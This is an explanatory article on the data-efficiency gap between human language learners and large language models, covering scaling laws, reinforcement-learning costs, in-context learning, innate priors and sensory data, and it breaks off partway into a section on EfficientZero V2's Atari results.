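# The data-efficiency gap between human language learners and large language models

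## What is being compared

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from far more language than any person encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 12. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is roughly 150,000 tokens for every word the child hears. Researchers call this difference the data-efficiency gap. Both figures depend on choices about what to count, which a later section examines.

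### How a language model learns from text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. Software splits a large body of text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rare word is several, and punctuation marks count too, so English text has about 1.3 tokens per word. The model takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next would have received a slightly higher probability. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion of them. The program repeats this prediction and adjustment across the whole body of text.

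Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Researchers average these values over text kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training text by memorising it.

Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs (single additions and multiplications). A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, that gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which matches the figure Meta reports.

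An epoch is one full pass over the training data. A model trained for four epochs on a billion tokens needs enough compute to process four billion, but it has only a billion unique tokens to learn from. Comparisons with children normally count only the unique tokens. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, generally does not count repeated passes as more text. Warstadt and colleagues defend this rule partly on the grounds that people also go back over some of what they have taken in, for instance when the brain replays memories.

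Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and do particular jobs. A finished model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, called in-context learning, as one of the main ways people now adapt models to new uses.

### Efficiency at equal performance

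Data efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Many writers call it sample efficiency. To compare two learners, one fixes a level of performance P, finds how much data each learner needs to get there, and divides:

data-efficiency multiple = (data the baseline needs to reach P) ÷ (data the better learner needs to reach P)

The figure of 150,000 is the ratio of the amounts of data two learners took in, but the learners did not reach the same abilities. Llama 3.1 writes computer code and answers questions in at least eight languages. Meta also did not stop training when the model's English matched a child's, which may have happened trillions of tokens earlier. A ratio at equal performance could therefore be much smaller than 150,000, and its size depends heavily on the level of performance chosen.

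*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. RoBERTa is a 2019 model that learns by filling in hidden words.

| Ability | Where the improvement came |
|---|---|
| Agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject | Nearly all between 1 million and 10 million words |
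| Parts of speech and sentence structure | About 90% of it by roughly 10 million words |
| Links between distant words, as in questions | 90% of it between 1 million and 100 million words |
| Using common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to | Mostly between 1 billion and 30 billion words |
| SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks | Fastest above 1 billion words on most tasks, and still going at 30 billion |

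At 100 million words, about a child's intake, the models came within 9 percentage points of people on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs by one small edit. Three hundred times more text added only 6 points. The gap is therefore modest when measured by grammar, but for SuperGLUE a child's intake is at least hundreds of times too little text. Even the model with 30 billion words never really learned one category, subtle contrasts between quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least", so no multiple can be calculated for that ability. These models were small by present standards, and apart from BLiMP most of the scores compare them with one another, not with people, so the order in which the abilities appear is better evidence than the exact word counts.

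Vocabulary is likely to give yet another answer, since learners seldom meet rare words and keep picking them up long after their grammar has levelled off. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank considered a more demanding ability, reasoning about an unfamiliar task, such as learning the rules of a new board game. He judged that models with human-sized training data had almost no in-context learning, and put the gap at up to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for even the most literate adults. He also suspected that unequal testing inflates the gap, since researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help but often test models on complex reasoning. Benchmarks such as MEWL, a set of word-learning tasks, are attempts to test the two on equal terms.

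Loss is the most convenient measure for comparing one model with another, but it is hard to apply to children, who give no probabilities for the next word. Even between models, the data-efficiency multiple varies. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated that their methods, given unlimited compute, reach the same loss as a standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. When they trained an existing model further on mathematical text, the saving was 17.5-fold. The two experiments used different starting models, baselines and measures, so neither figure should be read as a correction of the other, and any such multiple should be reported with its test and baseline.

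### The scaling law

In 2022 a team at the AI company DeepMind measured how loss depends on the size of a model and the amount of its training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

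Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Language is partly unpredictable, and no amount of training reveals for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a model of limited size. It shrinks as the model grows.
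- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text. It shrinks as the text grows.

The first published constants were faulty, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again, with these results:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

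Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test its findings. Its size term is about 0.08 and its data term about 0.075, for a total loss near 1.97. With 130 million tokens, or about 100 million words, the data term alone would be about 2.2, roughly thirty times as large. This estimate is only a rough guide, because even the smallest data sets in the DeepMind experiments were much larger. Halving the data term takes between six and seven times as much text.

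The formula adds its terms together, so a bigger model reduces the size term and leaves the data term unchanged. Some arguments about the gap rely on this property, but it comes from the choice of equation, and other equations are possible. Researchers still build on the formula more than four years later. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps its three terms and extends D to give partial credit for repeated or paraphrased text, with the amount of credit depending on the size of the model. That paper uses a different body of text, and its data exponent is 0.435 and its E is 1.35. The constants depend on the data set and training recipe, so they are not facts about language in general.

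### Saving compute and saving text

The DeepMind study also changed how developers allocate their compute. The change illustrates how compute efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, can improve while data efficiency does not.

Earlier work had suggested that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three in this case. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, was trained on more than four times as much text, and did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60%.

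*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by a factor of 1.75 to 4, with larger savings at larger scales. Developers achieved this gain by training on more text. The methods of Kim and colleagues instead use a great deal of compute to save data. They train on the same text up to 16 times and average the predictions of several separately trained models. A report that training has become "more efficient" therefore does not show whether models need less text.

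### Why the gap matters for AI progress

Language models are trained on more and more text. OpenAI's GPT-3 used 300 billion tokens in 2020 and Chinchilla 1.4 trillion in 2022. Llama 3.1 used 15.6 trillion, and *UberWeb* (2026) lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The scaling law gives a reason to expect this growth to continue. If model size and text should grow in step, the text a developer wants rises with the square root of compute. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while text on the web grows by about 3%. Fourfold growth in compute would double the demand for text every year. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion.

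The stock of usable, public, human-written text available for training is finite, though estimates of its size vary. Frank warned in 2023 that developers could run out of good data, and suggested using more human-like learning strategies instead of looking for more data.

A learner as efficient as a child would hardly need more text than models are already trained on. A child becomes fluent on 100 million words, and Llama 3.1's training data holds about 12 trillion, some 120,000 times as many. But those 100 million words do not teach a child organic chemistry or contract law, and no learner can pick up a fact that its data neither states nor implies. Better learning would ease the shortage of text most where models now need thousands of examples of something a person grasps from a few, and would help less with knowledge that is written down in only one place.

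### Three views of the gap

One view is that models lack a learning method the brain has. *The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than models do, and that making current models larger cannot close the gap. A second view is that most of the gap comes from an unequal comparison, because a child starts with a prior (what a learner assumes or knows before seeing the data) shaped by evolution, and takes in years of sight, sound and touch that a word count leaves out. A third view is that the gap will close in time, or that AI can keep advancing even if it doesn't. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), for example, predicts that AI systems that do AI research will find a learning method that needs far less data.

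These views can overlap. Frank lists inborn knowledge and sensory experience among the likely explanations, but also expects part of the gap to remain under a fairer test. Evidence might settle some narrower disagreements. One is whether a model learns much more when its data resembles a child's experience, with pictures and speech as well as text. Another is how close known methods can come to a child's abilities on 100 million words, and whether the methods that help there still help at a thousand times the scale. A third is whether recent models improved because they became better at learning from each token or because developers trained them on better tokens, since the two explanations lead to different forecasts. The effect on the supply of text depends on whether data efficiency improves faster than demand for text grows.

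## The view that models lack a learning method the brain has

People who hold this view think the brain gets more out of each example than any current training method does, so they expect a gap to remain even if a model and a person start with the same knowledge and receive the same data. Word counts alone cannot establish this, because a child and an untrained model differ so much at the start. More persuasive arguments are based on how much additional data learners need to pick up one new skill when they already know a great deal.

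### The cost of an added skill

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, made this kind of argument in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He believes models have improved in recent years mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he doubts that they have become much better at learning from it. His main evidence comes from the stage after pretraining, when developers add skills to a model that has already read much of the internet.

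According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria. Mercor and Surge, two firms that recruit these experts, advertise for very narrow work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or drafting realistic securities filings. The industry that supplies this data earns billions of dollars a year.

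The model also has to practise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. One common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares many attempts at the same task:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Patel says this takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, whereas a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice. Expert examples have to come first, to raise the model's chance of success enough for practice to work. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem has only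 a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts.

Patel uses these costs to answer people who say that pretraining merely gives a model what evolution and childhood give a person. If that were true, a pretrained model should learn its next skill about as cheaply as an educated adult does. Patel says that a pretrained model, unlike an educated adult, cannot learn a new programming language without a hundred professors.

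The argument is good, but its numbers are rough. They come from what the industry buys, not from experiments that varied the number of experts and measured the result. Developers buy data as long as it pays for itself, so they may buy far more than a model needs. A model with millions of users must also handle every variant of a task, not just those an employee encounters at work.

Most of the practice material is also the model's own output, and it is debatable whether that counts as data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks it should count in comparisons with people. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played 40 million training games of chess or similar board games against itself. Byrnes says that number would matter even if the program could have learned the rules from a hundred games and played the rest "in its head". A person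 who rehearses something mentally stops paying attention to the outside world, so human rehearsal uses up learning time too. By that standard, Patel's thousands of attempts belong in the comparison. The BabyLM Challenge is more lenient and generally doesn't count repeated passes over the same text.

Patel also cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that a rival can copy data by putting questions to a public model but cannot copy training tricks that way, so data must drive progress. His earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* weakens this argument. There he predicted that once one company made headway on a new way of learning, others would work out how from using the product and soon replicate it. He also suggested that poached staff and rumours help keep any company from staying ahead. If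 methods spread as easily as data, rivals catching up quickly does not show which matters more. A later section covers attempts to measure the two separately, including an experiment by Patel and Han.

### Practice that does not carry over

If each skill needs its own experts and practice, learning one skill must help little with the next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers this the fundamental problem. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". Generalising means doing well in situations the training did not cover.

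Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and memorises every technique. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said models are like the first student, but even more extreme. Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations, and train models on all of them. The models become excellent at competitions, but their skill may not extend to ordinary programming. He suspected that developers also take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want their models to do well on, which would help explain why models at the time did better on tests than in real work.

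Part of the inefficiency has a more ordinary cause. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model gets a grade only when it finishes, perhaps after thousands of steps, and training applies that one grade to every step. A value function would give feedback sooner by estimating partway through whether things are going well, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training faster, but he also said that anything they do can be done without them, only more slowly, so he does not regard them as the answer to poor generalisation.

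Sutskever did not say what the answer is. When Patel asked what the second student had before those 100 hours, he called it the "it" factor. He also thought evolution might give people an advantage in some respects, which is part of the rival view that the comparison is unequal. His diagnosis carries weight because of his record in the field, but it is a judgement without measurements. He also has a commercial interest in it, since his company is betting on new research over scale alone. In the same interview he predicted that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming everything.

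### Eighteen years of experience and thirty hours of lessons

Byrnes argues that no known general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He reasons that if one could, someone would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. He includes the 18 years because he agrees that the common comparison between a teenager, who learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and self-driving systems trained on billions of miles is unfair. The teenager has also had many years to learn how objects move and how people behave.

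This test is fairer than the usual one, but it is a thought experiment. Nobody has built such a driver, which might also be because the model would be too large for a car's computer or too expensive to train. Byrnes anticipated both explanations and rejected them without giving his reasons.

Byrnes was replying to an essay on the web forum LessWrong whose author thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. The author responded with a prediction based on EfficientZero V2, a program that outscores people on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. He gave 60% odds that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. It would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computers in current Teslas. But a program that learns to drive from two years of driving would not meet Byrnes's challenge, which is to make use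 of 18 years spent on other things. The author agreed that a few ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a model of the world that carries over to new tasks. They mostly disagree about how large and how strange the missing piece is.

Byrnes thinks the difference in learning method is large. He lists several ways in which the brain differs from a very big language model. The brain keeps learning throughout life. It uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means it learns how the world responds to actions and can try out plans in imagination. It does not learn by pure imitation, as a model does in pretraining. The circuits of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, also look nothing like the layers of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is unclear from this list which of these differences, if any, accounts for the brain's efficiency.

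### How children gather their data

Developmental psychologists add that children learn quickly partly because of how they obtain their examples. In *Constructing language*, Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026) propose a constructivist framework in which children gradually build their knowledge of language from what they take in. The paper's main themes, according to its keywords, are a language-ready brain, a multimodal environment, active learning and dynamic development.

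*Brains over Bots* (2025), a statement from Rowland's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, explains what this means in practice. Children see, hear and touch things at the same time, and the different senses give them matching clues to what words mean. They also look for things to learn, by crawling towards a new toy or pointing at something interesting. How they learn changes as they grow, because new physical and social skills give them new sources of information. For instance, a baby who has learned to point can get adults to name things.

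Choosing one's own examples can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose someone has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 by asking whether it is greater than some other number. Halving the remaining range each time takes ten questions, while asking about numbers picked at random takes about 1,500 on average. Language is much messier than this game, so the example shows only that a large reduction is possible.

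The psychologists' contrast between active children and passive machines fits pretraining best, since a model doesn't choose its training text. It fits reinforcement learning less well because, as a commenter in the discussion with Byrnes pointed out, a model in that stage gets feedback on its own mistakes, as a person does. The commenter expects models to need less data as training continues to shift toward such feedback. Patel's figures suggest that this feedback is not enough by itself, because models still need very large numbers of attempts.

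Rowland and colleagues offer their framework as a guide for building theories of how children learn. Only a working model with these features could show how much of the gap they explain, and a later section covers models trained on recordings of children's lives. The role of the senses also supports the rival view. The institute says a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, or roughly 770 billion words at the child's intake given earlier of about 8 million words a year. This figure should not be given much weight because, like the 150,000-fold ratio, it does not compare the two learners at equal performance.

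### Learning from the prompt

In the argument about added skills, Patel compares an adult learning something new with a model whose parameters developers are still adjusting. In-context learning, which leaves the parameters fixed, often needs very few examples. According to the LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering, a leading model can use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, follow a codebase's conventions within a single session, and often pick up an invented notation from one example. The prompt changes the model's internal activity, layer by layer, until that activity represents the new task.

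On this account, pretraining is slow because it builds general concepts, and later learning is fast because it reuses them. In the essay's analogy, a child who already knows what animals are and what stripes look like can learn the word "zebra" from one example. If so, an adult learning a new skill should be compared with a trained model reading its prompt, and on many tasks the two need the same or nearly the same number of examples.

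Puzzle tests offer some evidence that a model can get by with few examples if it uses enough compute on them. In ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the solver must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, had claimed that language models have made no progress on data efficiency or generalisation. A reader of Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) objected that OpenAI's o3 model had reached human-level scores on ARC-AGI-1. Bouchard considered the result interesting but small. The model did make 1,024 attempts at each puzzle before combining them into one answer, but as the reader pointed out, earlier models would have failed with any number of attempts.

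The usual reply is that this kind of learning does not last. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), a model holds new information in a separate window of text that disappears when the conversation ends, and its parameters do not change. People keep what they learn and build on it. In the interview excerpt quoted in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Sutskever says that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely instead on continual learning, which goes on throughout life. His example is a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn.

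This reply partly changes the subject from how many examples a learner needs, where in-context learning does well, to how long it remembers them. Users can also save a model's notes and add them to the next prompt. This works well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that a human worker doesn't need a special training program for each small task in each laboratory. A useful test would be to give a model the same slides and corrections that a new laboratory assistant gets, and measure whether it reaches the same accuracy.

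Patel also argues that if AI companies expected models to learn on the job soon, they would have little reason to spend so much on teaching them skills beforehand. He accepts that it makes sense to teach models once, for all users, to use common tools such as web browsers. But most jobs depend on knowledge particular to one company, and in December 2025 he saw no reliable way for models to acquire it. The companies' spending is indirect evidence, since they might pay for the training because customers want those skills now.

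A stronger answer to the objection is that models acquire in-context learning only after slow training on far more words than people need to become quick learners. Frank judged that models trained on human-sized amounts of text have almost none of this ability. In-context learning therefore weakens Patel's claim about added skills, but it doesn't explain the gap in pretraining.

The complaint that models cannot retain what they learn may also become outdated. Globes reported in August 2026 that Safe Superintelligence appeared to have a model that updates its parameters while it reads a document. The report relied on unnamed experts, and the company had not commented.

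### Opposite forecasts from the same premise

Byrnes expects someone to find a much better algorithm. His guess, which the LessWrong essay quotes, is that one gaming graphics card would then be enough to train and run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues that the brain's computation sets an upper limit on what is needed. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but Byrnes estimates that it stores at most about 100 billion bits of learned information once redundancy is removed. That is about 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a gaming card.

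Byrnes says data efficiency is not his main reason for this estimate. It could not support the estimate alone, because many of the known ways to save data use extra compute, as Kim and colleagues' methods do. The LessWrong essay's author expects future methods to use extra compute too, and thinks training an AGI would take at least a thousand times the compute of the best consumer graphics card.

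Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) starts from the same premise and concludes that AGI is far away, with a chance of well under one in a thousand before the end of 2032. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games and then, by Bouchard's figure, played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, which means the human learns over 2,500 times faster. The LessWrong essay calculates about 13,300 years from AlphaStar's published training details, which would cut the ratio to under 600. Both ratios compare an experienced person with a program that began with no knowledge of the world.

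More generally, Bouchard points to skills for which large data sets do not exist. Privacy rules make recordings of psychotherapy sessions very scarce, so a system that needs a thousand times more examples than a trainee may never have enough. Many jobs also keep changing. Some leading StarCraft players believe AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who played it repeatedly learned to beat it, while it could not adapt to them.

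Later results have weakened other parts of the case. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but during 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Models can evidently make discoveries without learning as efficiently as people do, at least where a computer can check the answer, so poor data efficiency is a weaker guide to their limits than Bouchard assumed.

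The forecast is also stronger than the premise supports. If nobody knows how to close the gap, nobody knows how long it will take, which is no basis for a probability as low as one in a thousand. Bouchard comes close to saying this elsewhere when he calls it hopeless to guess whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away, though he still rules out the next few years. Byrnes has said that his and Bouchard's positions on the missing ingredient are compatible. They differ over how soon someone might find it and how dangerous that would be.

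Patel's forecast falls between theirs. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, and he expected AGI within a decade or two. He found it very implausible that automated AI researchers without a child's basic learning abilities would discover the missing method. By June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he was treating that as an open question.

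## The view that most of the gap comes from an unequal comparison

People who hold this view accept that models need far more text than children, but they doubt that the brain learns in a radically better way. A language model starts from random numbers and gets only text, whereas a newborn's brain has a structure shaped by evolution, a child takes in much more than words, and an adult's brain has many more connections than any current model has parameters.

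The 2026 LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering makes this case at length. Its author believes that several such differences together explain most of the gap and that their importance varies between comparisons. The essay does not estimate how much of the language gap each one explains, which matters because some of the arguments are much stronger than others.

### Prior knowledge

A prior saves data because it leaves the learner fewer possibilities to rule out. To find the right rule among a million equally likely ones, a learner needs about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If it already knows that only eight of them are plausible, it needs three answers.

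Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested how much people depend on such knowledge. They built a simple computer game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink enemy, and they did not tell players the goal. They then made versions that hid or contradicted something a player would normally take for granted, but kept the route to the door the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

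| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Gravity pulls sideways, or the arrow keys are reversed | About 3 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects appear as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Pictures mislead, with coins and ice cream in place of dangers | 6.1 minutes |
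| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual cues about objects are hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty, because the people who struggled most were probably the most likely to quit.

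Dubey and colleagues also trained an AI agent on versions of a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of these things. But it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to the agent's convolutional network, a design that detects the same visual patterns anywhere in an image. A designer can evidently build in a useful prior without any training data.

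These results show that prior knowledge matters a great deal, but they leave much of the gap unexplained. In the smaller game with its normal pictures, people needed about 3,000 actions and the agent about 4 million, or some 1,300 times as many. At the same pace, 20 minutes of play is about 60,000 actions, so people without their usual visual cues would still be more than 60 times as efficient as the agent, and on a harder game. This comparison is rough, and the players still knew that things fall, what arrow keys do and that games have goals.

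The experiment is also better evidence about adults learning a new task than about children learning to speak. Much of what the players knew came from their own experience. Infants seem to treat objects as connected wholes by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Such experience helps explain why a teenager learns to drive quickly. But a count of the words a child hears starts at birth, so it leaves out only what the child was born with or learned without words.

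A commenter on the LessWrong essay cited a program whose designers had built in human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games nearly as efficiently as people do. Another commenter objected that the program did not use deep learning, the method behind language models. The program supports the general point about priors, but it does not show how a neural network could acquire them efficiently.

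#### Is grammar partly innate?

The best-known claim about inborn knowledge of language is nativism, the view associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky that part of grammar is innate. One standard argument for it concerns how children learn to ask questions. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves "is" to the front. A child might conclude that the rule is to move the first "is" or to move the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for short sentences, but for "The man who is tall is happy", the first rule gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which is wrong.

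Nativists argue that children rarely hear the sentences that would rule out the wrong rule, and that parents seldom correct their grammar, yet children hardly ever make this mistake. They infer that children consider only rules based on sentence structure. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

Language models weaken the argument for innate grammar. They have no grammar built in, yet the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 million words scored close to people on a grammar test. This doesn't refute nativism, because children speak grammatically years before they have heard 100 million words and may acquire grammar in a different way. But even if nativists are right, innate grammar would explain little of the overall gap, which is much larger for common sense and language understanding than for grammar.

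#### What fits in the genome

Patel's main reply to the argument from evolution is that the genome is too small to have given children anything like the parameters of a trained model. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. (*The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes because it counts a full byte for each pair.) The parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much. Only 1 to 2% of the genome codes for proteins, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

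Evolution could still have given people a good way of learning, since instructions for learning take up far less space in the genome than what is learned. A preference for rules based on sentence structure would fit easily too. Patel himself suggests that evolution found the right settings and loss functions (the measures of error that learning tries to reduce), while the equivalent of training happens during life.

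Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research and once worked on neuroscience at DeepMind, developed this idea in a December 2025 interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Developers usually train models with one simple loss function, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced many complicated loss functions for different parts of the brain, which switch on at different stages of development and together would act as a curriculum.

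One difficulty is that evolution could not have given people specific instincts for most of the things they learn to care about. Marblestone's answer draws on a theory of Byrnes's. People flinch by instinct when something small and dark scuttles towards them. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch, using everything the person knows about the world. It learns that the word "spider" often comes before a flinch, so the word alone can cause unease. In this way, a crude instinct can become attached to ideas that did not exist when it evolved.

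This account is speculative, as Marblestone acknowledges, and it partly supports both sides. If inborn rewards make children efficient, comparing a child with an untrained model is unfair, but models would also be missing something important, as Patel and Byrnes maintain. The LessWrong essay accepts that rewards probably play a part and gives curiosity as the best example. Agent57, a DeepMind program rewarded for finding new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including some where earlier programs had rarely found any reward. According to the essay, Byrnes thinks that rewards explain little of the gap and that an undiscovered form of model-based reinforcement learning explains most of it.

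### What a child sees, hears and touches

A word count leaves out nearly everything a child perceives. According to the essay, children learn most of what a word means by interacting with the world, and then attach the word to something they already understand. A model trained only on text has to infer meanings from how words occur together.

Estimates of how much data the senses provide vary widely. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a child takes in about 1.15 petabytes through the eyes before the age of four, 57 times the 20 terabytes needed to store 10 trillion tokens of text. He assumed 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours.

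The essay's author considers this too high. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 80, and the two eyes see much the same scene. The author's own estimate runs to age 12 and uses a larger body of text, in line with recent open models:

- **Vision:** 1 million fibres × 10 bits a second × 1.2 for the second eye × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
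- **Text:** 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

By this count, a child's eyes deliver about 15 times as much information as the text does. The count uses 4 bits per token, on the assumption that English carries about one bit of new information per character. If each token counts as the 16 bits it takes to store, the ratio falls to about four.

Patel estimates a person's total sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which is less than leading models read. He gives no calculation, but the figure works out to between 25 and 2,500 tokens per waking second. At 4 bits per token, the essay's estimate for vision alone is equivalent to 3 million tokens a second. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand because nobody knows how much of what the eyes send is worth learning from. Most of it repeats what they sent a moment earlier. The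 essay concedes that it has not removed all of this repetition, so its ratio of 15 probably overstates its case.

Patel and Byrnes both reply that people who are born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense. Byrnes adds that vision supplies more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he gave this figure from memory without checking it. If he is right, people born blind go without nearly all of the data in the essay's estimate and are no less intelligent. Neither cites a study, but it is widely accepted that blindness and deafness do not in themselves lower general intelligence.

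The reply is strong against the idea that the quantity of sensory data makes people intelligent, but weaker against the idea that some experience of the world makes words much easier to learn, because a blind child still hears, touches and moves about. Even 1% of the essay's estimate for vision would be some 46,000 times the information in 100 million words, at the same 4 bits per token. As Byrnes points out, developers train leading models on images as well as text, so a fair comparison that adds vision to the child's total should also add it to the model's.

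The language exposure of deaf people also makes the gap look larger. Patel estimates that a hearing person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. He argues that a deaf person who relies on signing and reading takes in far fewer and still becomes fully capable. A later section covers a more direct test of the sensory argument, which is to train models on recordings of what children see and hear.

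### Replay and imagined experience

The brain may also learn from each experience more than once. The hippocampus, a structure involved in memory, replays recent events during rest and sleep, and people can imagine what would happen if they acted differently. The essay's author, like Byrnes, thinks the brain uses some form of model-based reinforcement learning. Two AI systems built on this idea show how much real experience it can save.

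#### Two hours of Atari

EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) learns to predict how a game will respond to each action. Before it moves, it uses these predictions to look several steps ahead and compare the likely results. It also re-evaluates earlier play using what it has learned since, so it can keep learning from the same two hours of play.

The researchers tested it on 26 Atari games, scoring each like this:

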